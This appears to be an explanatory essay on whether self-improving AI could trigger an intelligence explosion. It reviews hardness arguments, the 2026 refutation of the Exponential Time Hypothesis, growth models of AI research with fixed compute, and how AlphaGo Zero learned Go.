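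Naam's first post also has a well-known figure that does not fit this model. He wrote that under a square law, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI "only 70% as intelligent as itself". The figure seems to come from √2, which is 1.41, or about 70% of 2. But this calculation is right only if a mind of ability 1 can build nothing better than ability 1, and the team in Naam's example, with an ability of 1, has just built an AI of ability 2. By the rule in his second post, that AI's successor would have an ability of 2.83, which is 41% better than the AI itself. Gwern also noticed that the AI could copy itself to produce a new AI 100% as intelligent.

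Naam's model fits some software. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes what happens when a program that makes other programs faster works on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. But this program only applies the tricks it started with, while an AI researcher might invent new ones.

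The most important assumption in Naam's model is that the computers stay the same. Naam himself noted that his curves left out the benefit of new hardware over time. Suppose each new mind gets twice as many computers as the one before, and that twice as many computers can do twice the work. The mind of ability 2 can then handle a difficulty of 16 and build a mind of ability 4, which builds one of ability 8. Ability no longer has a ceiling, and it doubles every time the stock of computers doubles. This is roughly what people mean when they say that self-improving AI would move at the pace of its hardware. Later researchers study the same question with continuous growth equations and try to measure the numbers that Naam had to assume.

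### What chess ratings measure

The computer scientist Ed Felten made the objection from chess, which Princeton CITP published. He plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win 64% of the time. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially better designers would produce only steady progress.

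But Elo is a compressed scale. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by another 1.8. The straight line in Felten's graph would become an exponential curve if the graph showed the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Gwern gives an example from 2016, when the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358 and the world champion Magnus Carlsen had peaked at 2882. By the Elo formula, Komodo would score about 94% against him in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

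To apply the chess data to self-improvement, we would need to know whether an AI's skill as a designer behaves like a chess program's rating or like its odds of winning, and Felten's graph doesn't show which. He did not claim to know, and said only that people who predict an explosion should explain why returns would not diminish. That seems a fair reply to Good's "unquestionably".

Gwern thinks diminishing returns are real but matter less than they seem. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a cat's has about 760 million. People may not be 113 times as intelligent as cats by any sensible measure, but only people have travelled to the Moon. This is a good argument against the view that AI will never matter much. It is weaker on how long each improvement will take, because evolution needed millions of years to add those neurons.

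### What worst-case hardness leaves out

Naam also appealed to problems that computer scientists consider exponentially hard, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem). Gwern replies that such results usually concern exactly optimal answers to the hardest possible cases, and that people rarely need to solve such cases or find an exact optimum. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. They have also found exactly optimal routes for up to 85,900 cities.

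Go is another example. In the worst case, even deciding who should win from a given position on a large enough board is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem. Programs can beat every human player without solving Go because they only need to choose better moves than people do. Gwern quotes a similar argument from the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, that dangerous robots would not need to solve hard problems perfectly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

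More intelligence can improve solutions to problems that can only ever be solved approximately, contrary to Yampolskiy's argument that such improvements will come from more hardware instead. People have found better approximations for the travelling salesman problem by thinking of better methods, and the theory doesn't show how close to perfect an existing approximation is. AI research is entirely a matter of approximations, because researchers are looking for a network better than last year's rather than the best possible one.

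Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. It describes how the work grows as a problem gets bigger, so it treats two programs as equal even if one is always a thousand times slower. That difference is enormous to a company with a fixed number of chips. Gwern adds that an AI can often get more chips. The argument from hardness assumes it can't, which makes sense only for an AI that stays on one computer.

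Another novelist, William Hertling, agreed with Naam that AI would not take off within days, but for a more practical reason. He imagined a first AI that needs 10,000 computers to run. To improve itself, it has to test 1,000 ideas, each of which takes ten hours of training and two of checking. The AI is too big to run the tests in parallel, so they take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

But Hertling expected hardware to get about a hundred times better in ten years, so the same AI would need only 100 computers. The original 10,000 could then test a hundred ideas at a time and finish in five days. After another ten years a single computer would be enough, and this "soft takeoff", as he called it, could lead to a whole civilisation of such AIs.

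Hertling's numbers are invented, but his example separates two ways to speed up the work. Better hardware cuts the round from 500 days to 5, but takes ten years to arrive. An AI that could reject nine out of ten ideas just by thinking would cut the round to 50 days immediately, on existing computers. Whether an AI could do that depends on whether AI research is more like Go or more like chemistry.

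Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to show that thinking would not be enough. He considered an agent that predicts the world by updating its beliefs from evidence, and listed four ways it might improve. It could calculate its updates more accurately, but not beyond perfect accuracy. It could calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better beliefs, but it can't know which beliefs are better without evidence. Or it could get more data, which requires interacting with the outside world. Benthall concluded that such an agent would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

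All four limits are real, but they matter only if AI is close to them. Benthall did not estimate how far today's programs are from the best use of their hardware. The training compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which shows that AI in 2019 was far from that point.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gwern's first suggestion for getting around a hard problem was that its difficulty might rest on a false conjecture. AI systems refuted one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026.

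The hypothesis is about the logic problem 3-SAT, which can be described with *n* two-position switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods take about 1.31ⁿ, which is far fewer but still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is a limit to such improvements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis formally as the existence of a constant ε above zero such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time.

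The new algorithms take

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so for big enough problems the algorithms beat 1.31ⁿ, 1.01ⁿ and every other exponential, and there is no floor. They can also count all the settings that work.

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on October 16 and checked it the next day in Lean, a proof-checking language. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* reports that Anthropic's model found its own proof on the same day. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On October 25, the day before OpenAI's announcement, the blog of Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) happened to publish a post about when it is plausible that a result is optimal.

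Ryan Williams of MIT had doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Still, hundreds of researchers had built on the hypothesis for 27 years without finding the flaw.

The refutation has wide consequences in theory. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, showed that an ordinary computer can imitate an idealised one that always guesses right. The time needed to imitate *t* steps grows more slowly than any exponential in *t*. But some problems may not benefit. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses network problems whose solution must be one connected piece. The natural way to translate this condition into 3-SAT needs about *n* log *n* switches for a network of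 *n* points, and the extra switches cancel out all the time the new algorithm saves.

The refutation makes no practical difference yet. With a million switches, log log *n* divided by √log *n* is about 0.97, so even without the hidden constant factor the exponent is hardly smaller than *n*. With 10⁸⁰ switches, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, it is still about half of *n*, and older methods already get it below 0.4*n*. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) worked out where Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older ones, using Claude models for much of the work. Even after improvements, the estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2 to the power 8.6 billion switches. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can overtake the older ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

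Most of the old conclusions about hardness also survive with small changes. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. In terms of 3-SAT, it rules out algorithms that take $2^{n^c}$ steps for any *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not that fast. Under the old hypothesis, finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network once could not take much less than $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. The weaker hypothesis rules out doing it in $2^{n^{0.49}}$ steps, which is nearly the same limit.

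The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the new algorithm is not quick in this sense. Since *n*² is 2 to the power 2 log *n*, the exponent of a quick algorithm would have to grow like log *n*, but the new algorithm's exponent grows almost like *n*.

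So the new procedure comes with a proof but is useless at any size that will ever occur. AI researchers need a method that helps in practice, such as one that saves 30% on next year's training run, even if nobody can prove anything about it. They can't use complexity theory to determine whether such a method exists, so they look for it by experiment.

### Machine learning as an experimental science

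In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the field's main conference for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He credited alchemists with real achievements, such as metallurgy and dyes, but he did not want to depend on alchemy for health care. He described how a colleague's model suddenly stopped learning because someone had changed how the underlying software rounded numbers.

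Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied within a day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He pointed out that engineers built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, and that telescopes came before the theory of optics. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, because theory could not guarantee that they would.

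Although Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about whether researchers should be ashamed of the state of the field, they agreed that practice was well ahead of theory.

Batch normalisation, one of Rahimi's examples, supports this especially well. It rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a network, which makes training faster and more reliable. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping the range of these numbers stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT made the numbers unstable again by adding noise after the rescaling, and the networks still trained about as well. So the technique had spread through the field with an explanation that was mostly wrong. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, tested several variants of one of its parts and found some that did better. He offered no explanation and put their success down to "divine benevolence".

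Theory has also failed on more basic points. Training adjusts a network in small steps, and according to textbooks, it is stable only if the steps are smaller than a limit that depends on how sharply the error curves. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that training ordinary networks routinely breaks this condition. The curvature rises until the steps reach the limit, then stays near that level while the error keeps falling. Theorists have partly explained why, but only after the experiment revealed the behavior.

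Theory has had real successes in AI research. The best step size for a small network is usually wrong for a big one, so companies used to search for good settings again at larger sizes. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out, largely by mathematical reasoning, how to scale a network so that the best settings stay nearly the same as it gets wider. In 2022 they reported choosing the settings on a network with 40 million adjustable numbers and using them on one with 6.7 billion. The bigger network did better than the published version of the same size, and the search took only 7% as much computing as one full training run.

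But their method carries over the settings for a design that researchers have already chosen. It doesn't help them choose a design, and small experiments can mislead them about which one is better. In 2020 researchers at Google compared transformers with an older kind of network for recognising images. The older kind did better when both were trained on about 1.3 million images, but transformers did better with 300 million. Anyone who had run only the smaller experiment would have dropped the better design. This is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning a better method whose advantage grows with the training compute used. An AI searching for such improvements can't save much compute by keeping its experiments small.

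AI researchers have built a counterpart to chemistry's big collections of calculations. In 2019 a team from Google trained about 423,000 different small image networks, several times each, and published all the results as NAS-Bench-101. Anyone can look up how well one of those designs performs, or train a program to predict it. The training took more than a hundred years of computing time on Google's AI chips, even though the networks were tiny. No company can train 423,000 designs at the size of a modern language model, so a program that predicts which of them will work has to learn mostly from small runs, and the ranking may not hold at full size.

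## Growth models with a fixed supply of computers

Naam's minds stop improving partly because each one has to build its successor from scratch in the same fixed period, whereas real researchers build on earlier improvements. The economist Charles Jones published an equation for this kind of cumulative progress in 1995 to explain economic growth, and most recent models of self-improving AI start from it.

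### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for software efficiency, the amount of research work that AI software gets out of a given chip, and *L* for research labour. Jones's equation, applied to AI, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the rate at which efficiency rises, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work, since researchers working at the same time sometimes pursue the same idea. With λ = 0.75, doubling the staff speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.68. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to $L^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$, so with β = 0.5 and a fixed staff, the growth rate halves every time efficiency quadruples.

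A lab can keep growth steady by hiring. With these values of λ and β, each doubling of the staff offsets the slowdown from one and a half doublings of efficiency. The ratio λ/β, here 1.5, is called the returns to research, or *r*.

Once AI can do all the research, the lab no longer needs to hire. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the next step. Research labour is now the number of AI researchers that the lab's chips can run, which is the stock of chips *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Substituting *L* = *CA* gives

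$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Higher efficiency now has two effects. It adds researchers, which speeds up progress, but it also means that the easy ideas have already been found, which slows progress down. If λ is greater than β, so that *r* is above 1, the first effect is larger, and growth is faster than any exponential even though the number of chips is fixed.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI can do expert-level research at today's running costs, one leading company's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. The larger workforce would make self-improvement fast at first, but whether it then speeds up or slows down depends on *r*.

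If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, then *r* is 1.5 and the growth rate of efficiency rises as $A^{0.25}$, so each doubling takes about 84% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months. Infinitely many such doublings take only about 75 months in total, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after a little over six years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Something would stop the process first, but efficiency could rise a long way before then. In this example, after five years and eight months, efficiency has risen 10,000-fold and its growth rate is ten times what it was at the start.

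Now suppose that ideas get harder to find twice as quickly, so that β is 1 and *r* is 0.75. Each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. The first takes 12 months, the second 14.3, the third 17 and the tenth almost five years. Efficiency grows without limit, unlike in Naam's model, but its growth rate falls towards zero. In both examples AI does all the research and builds its own successors, which Good thought was enough for an explosion.

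Readers who compare papers need to watch the letter *r*. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, as here, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give the conversion:

$$1+\lambda-\beta = 1+\beta(r-1)$$

With *r* = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.25. Both *r* and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress speeds up, but *r* = λ/β alone does not determine how sharply. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, *r* is still 1.5, but the exponent is only 1.1, and the 75 months become almost fifteen years.

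Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, with more and more copies of an equally able researcher. Its estimate is conservative in that a real AI could also work on becoming cleverer. But it may also overestimate progress, because Ord notes that even unlimited efficiency might not make AI good at tasks whose answers can't be marked automatically.

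### Adding experiments

In this equation chips do only one job, which is to run AI researchers. The researchers never need a chip for an experiment. Economists have a formula for work that needs two inputs, the constant-elasticity formula, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

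Here *Y* is the pace of research, *K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α reflects how much of the work depends on compute. The number ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other, and is related to the elasticity of substitution by σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is negative, *K* stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, then $L^{\rho}$ approaches zero and the pace of research approaches $\alpha^{1/\rho}$. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), this limit is $0.5^{-5} = 32$, so unlimited numbers of perfect researchers could make research at most 32 times as fast. With ρ = −1 the limit is 2, as Amdahl's law gives for a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for computers.

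The table works out the formula for equal weights and a fixed supply of experimental compute.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times | Pace with 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

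Forethought argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results early on, and that the results differ greatly only after labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table broadly supports this for the first tenfold increase, but by the time labour has grown a thousandfold, the results already differ by a factor of three.

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. With ρ = −0.2, a weight of one-third on compute raises it from 32 to 243, and a weight of two-thirds lowers it to 7.6. If a company spends its money where it does most good, as is usually assumed, the weight roughly equals compute's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would favour the lower ceiling if compute made up most of the rest.

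Even if research reached the ceiling of 32 times today's pace, it would later slow down, because ideas keep getting harder to find and more labour could no longer speed up the work. In this model, the acceleration eventually ends for any ρ below 0 if experimental compute stays fixed. With ρ at −0.1 that might happen only after an enormous amount of progress, while with ρ at −1 the acceleration would hardly begin.

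### Whether the ceiling would matter

The case for a low ceiling rests partly on estimates from other industries. Forethought quotes an argument by the research organisation Epoch AI that starts from an estimate of 0.7 for how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. Epoch thought a value this low would stop a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100.

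Forethought thinks these figures are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate them by comparing situations where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas self-improving AI would change it by factors of thousands. This is a good reason to distrust the figures, but the true ceiling could be lower as well as higher, because nobody has tested the formula at such extremes.

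The figures also don't account for how clever or fast the workers are. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were raised from the level of its median researcher to that of its best. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that guess is right, better researchers alone would take a lab past the manufacturing ceiling, without any superhuman ability.

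Another argument is that organisations adapt over time. A factory that hires more workers has too few machines for them over the first few years, but over decades it finds ways of working that suit the new mix. This may be why long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. The AI could probably plan the changes that quickly, but it might need experiments to find out whether they work.

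Forethought also mentions an extreme case in which infinitely many AI researchers do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so labour can in principle replace compute completely. This does not help a lab with a fixed stock of chips, because its AI researchers run on chips too, and a language model uses far more computation to multiply two numbers in words than a chip uses to multiply them directly.

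A more practical argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. *K* then grows along with *L*, and the ceiling rises. The sceptic can answer that only big experiments are informative. A lab can run at most a hundred experiments at once that each use 1% of its chips, however good its software is.

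Forethought points out that over the past ten years the biggest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so experiments close to that size have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against the view that progress depends only on the number of such experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because labs' total experimental compute and staff grew rapidly over the same period.

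The crux for Chan and colleagues is similarly whether experiments must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs. They write that the limited data suggest software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments must grow this way. They do not know whether they must, because it is unclear how well small runs can predict what works at a much larger scale.

Forethought's last argument is that the formula describes a process limited by its weakest part, while AI research may offer several routes to the same goal. A lab might learn from small experiments, design better ones, or write better software around an existing model. It needs only one route that uses little compute. This seems right, although the routes that use the least compute may also run out soonest.

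Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It tentatively puts the chance of a very large explosion at 10–40%, meaning software improvements in less than a year equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. The guess rests largely on a judgement, drawn from conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, that ceilings below 10, and probably those below 30, are implausible. These arguments are suggestive, but someone who thinks the ceiling is 6 could reasonably keep that view.

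### The time round the loop

The growth equation also assumes that a better idea speeds up research immediately. In practice, an improvement in training doesn't help the AI researchers until someone has trained a model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. In the example with *r* = 1.5, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes three months and every later one takes less, so from then on the equation includes research by models that would still be in training.

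Ord replaces the smooth curve with a series of rounds. In each round, the current AI builds an improved one, and the time this takes is the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount to the AI's ability, so ability can become infinite only after infinitely many rounds. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if the generation time keeps shrinking, and quickly enough. It does in Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, where AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. This doubles their own speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and all the doublings fit into four years.

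Ord proves that progress reaches a vertical asymptote, a date by which the curve passes every height, if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If every round takes at least a week, at most 53 can finish in a year, so their finite gains can't add up to infinity. Even rounds that shrink towards zero may not shrink fast enough to have a finite total length. For example, an endless series of rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would take forever.

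The size of the gains therefore has little effect on whether ability reaches a vertical asymptote. An AI will not reach one if its rounds all take the same time, even if it multiplies its ability by a huge and growing factor each round. Gains that get smaller each round can still produce an asymptote, as long as they add up to infinity and the rounds shorten fast enough.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program that gives it instructions and tools. But those loops improve only a small part of the system, and Ord expects their gains to run out if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades.

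When the supply of computers is fixed, part of the generation time comes from a shortage of compute. A lab that uses all its chips for a training run can finish sooner only by training with less computation. Chan and colleagues expect better training methods to help. Labs can also improve one model repeatedly after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues add that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

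Progress can still be fast without the asymptote. Li and colleagues put a fixed delay into the growth equation, so that research depends on AI labour from some months earlier, and proved that any such delay removes the asymptote. With *r* at about 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If efficiency had risen a hundredfold by some point in that phase, it would be up about 10,000-fold six months later and 100-million-fold six months after that. The proof does not cover loops in which some improvements take effect immediately.

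Ord considers a gentler path more plausible, in which each round improves the AI by a fixed percentage. Growth accelerates while automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and then levels off as the AI approaches some limit. That limit could come from the chip design, the type of algorithm, or training data that lack information about a subject. Society could be in trouble well before then, because even if AI research ran at ten times its present speed without accelerating further, each year would bring a decade of progress at today's pace.

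Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studied delay with a method similar to those used to study epidemics. He defined a reproduction number, which compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. If the number is above 1, a small gain leads to bigger gains in later rounds, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. More chips or staff make research faster in his basic model, but they do not change the reproduction number or overcome the delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the effect of a gain can at most double every six months, however many chips the lab has.

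In Burtsev's model, the amplification always ends if an approach to AI has a limit, because research becomes extremely hard near that limit. A new approach could restart it. He also showed that several labs can have a combined reproduction number above 1 even when each lab's own number is below 1, because they learn from one another. In his simulations, the time between human-level AI and far superhuman AI ranges from less than half a year to decades, but he chose the inputs to illustrate different patterns rather than to make forecasts.

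### Different abilities and different shortages

If a growth model measures AI progress with a single number for efficiency, enough weak researchers are equivalent to one strong researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

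If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit the speed of research. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the number of human researchers stays the same and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, then even unlimited AI labour can make research at most 100 times as fast as it would be with people alone. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with the same number of chips, so each task gets less computing power. An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and in this model extra improvement in one can't make up for too little in the other.

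Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn at random from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident in the result that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which he acknowledges may be one of the biggest obstacles. A shortage of experiments would be a third way to fail, so including it should lower the 49%. But the model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing which ideas to try. That could raise the figure and would reduce the number of experiments the AI needs.

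Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a network whose arrows show what each input helps to produce. A shortage of human labour, experimental compute or chips for running AI researchers can slow the search for better algorithms. A shortage of data or training compute may instead leave a lab unable to turn excellent algorithms into a more capable model.

To find out whether the loop sustains itself, they multiply the strengths of the arrows around it, then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. If the total is below 1, growth fades. Suppose that algorithms 1% better make a model 0.5% more capable, and that a model 1% more capable speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.8%. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect is 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is too low to sustain growth. In the simple case where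 AI labour is *CA*, the total is 1 + λ − β. Weakening any arrow weakens the whole loop, so a total that starts above 1 can fall below it when some input runs short.

Improving only part of a model's computation can produce a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose the computation divides equally between two processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they made that process a thousand times as efficient, the model would still use just over half as much computation as before. Further progress would then depend on the other process.

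Improvements that depend on scale could cause a similar halt. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability is its training compute *T* multiplied by the quality of its algorithms *A*, except that quality above *T* has no effect. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further does nothing until the lab gets more chips. They also suggest that this might be too gloomy. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had.

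The supply of computers would probably not stay fixed for long, because better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model, where it can sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. But the loop would be too slow to drive an explosion that lasts only months.

### What the equations leave open

These models show which quantities matter (*r*, the elasticity of substitution, compute's share of the work, and the shortest possible generation time) but not what their values are. Tadepalli calculated that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in his model, compared with 24% for his other five inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by about a factor of ten. Published central estimates of *r* range from about 0.8 to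 4, on both sides of the threshold.

Close to the threshold, small errors in the parameters greatly change the model's prediction. If λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, efficiency becomes infinite after about 145 years when β is 0.74, but never does when β is 0.76. The tenth doubling takes 11.3 months with the lower β and 12.8 months with the higher one, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data.

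Precise measurements today would not settle the matter either, because the values can change. Ord points out that neither a few months of accelerating growth nor a period of slow growth shows whether an asymptote is coming, since later rounds could be faster or slower. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and recommends that labs report their generation times.

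Even if λ and β were constant and known exactly, they would not determine when the asymptote occurs. Li and colleagues simulated improvements arriving at random, using illustrative values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, with efficiency at first doubling roughly every 4.5 months. When each improvement raised efficiency by 1%, 90% of the simulated asymptotes fell between 15.5 and 17.9 months from the start. When each improvement doubled efficiency, the 90% range was 9.7 to 31.9 months.

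## Experiments in fields with fixed rules

Growth models require an assumption about how quickly research gets harder. Researchers can measure some of this directly in fields with fixed rules, such as Go and mathematics. In Go, they can also distinguish a program's progress at the game from progress in AI research, which here means learning to build programs that learn Go with less computation.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

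In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started with only the rules and a neural network set to random values.

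The network takes in a position and the moves that led to it. It gives a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. At first, both outputs are useless.

To choose a move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations. At each position on the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

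where $Q$ is the average result of the continuations it has tried through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times it has tried the move, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the program has made 100 tries. A move with a probability of 0.4 and 60 tries gets a bonus of about 0.07, while a move with a probability of 0.1 and only 4 tries gets 0.2. The program will look at the neglected move next unless its average result is worse by more than about 0.13. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning there, and the program updates the averages along the path.

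This search finds better moves than the network does alone, so the program can use the search to train the network. It plays games against itself and records, for every position, the share of tries that went to each move (π) and who eventually won (*z*). Training then adjusts the network's probabilities *p* and its estimate *v* to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme numbers in the network. The first term is small when the network predicts the winner, and the second is small when it predicts the search's choices. A better network then makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to learn from. DeepMind's program also tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used it to generate more games only if it won more than 55% of them.

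AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It played the match on one machine with four TPUs, Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. Training took far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, playing the training games one at a time would have taken about twelve years, so some 1,500 must have been running at once. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

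Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. It was stronger at first and better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day. That program still depended on computation during play. Its larger version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

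### The falling cost of learning Go

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without people, but people used experiments to design how it learned. Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same games and played them against one another. A newer network design added more than 600 Elo points, and using one network instead of two to predict moves and winners added about 600 more.

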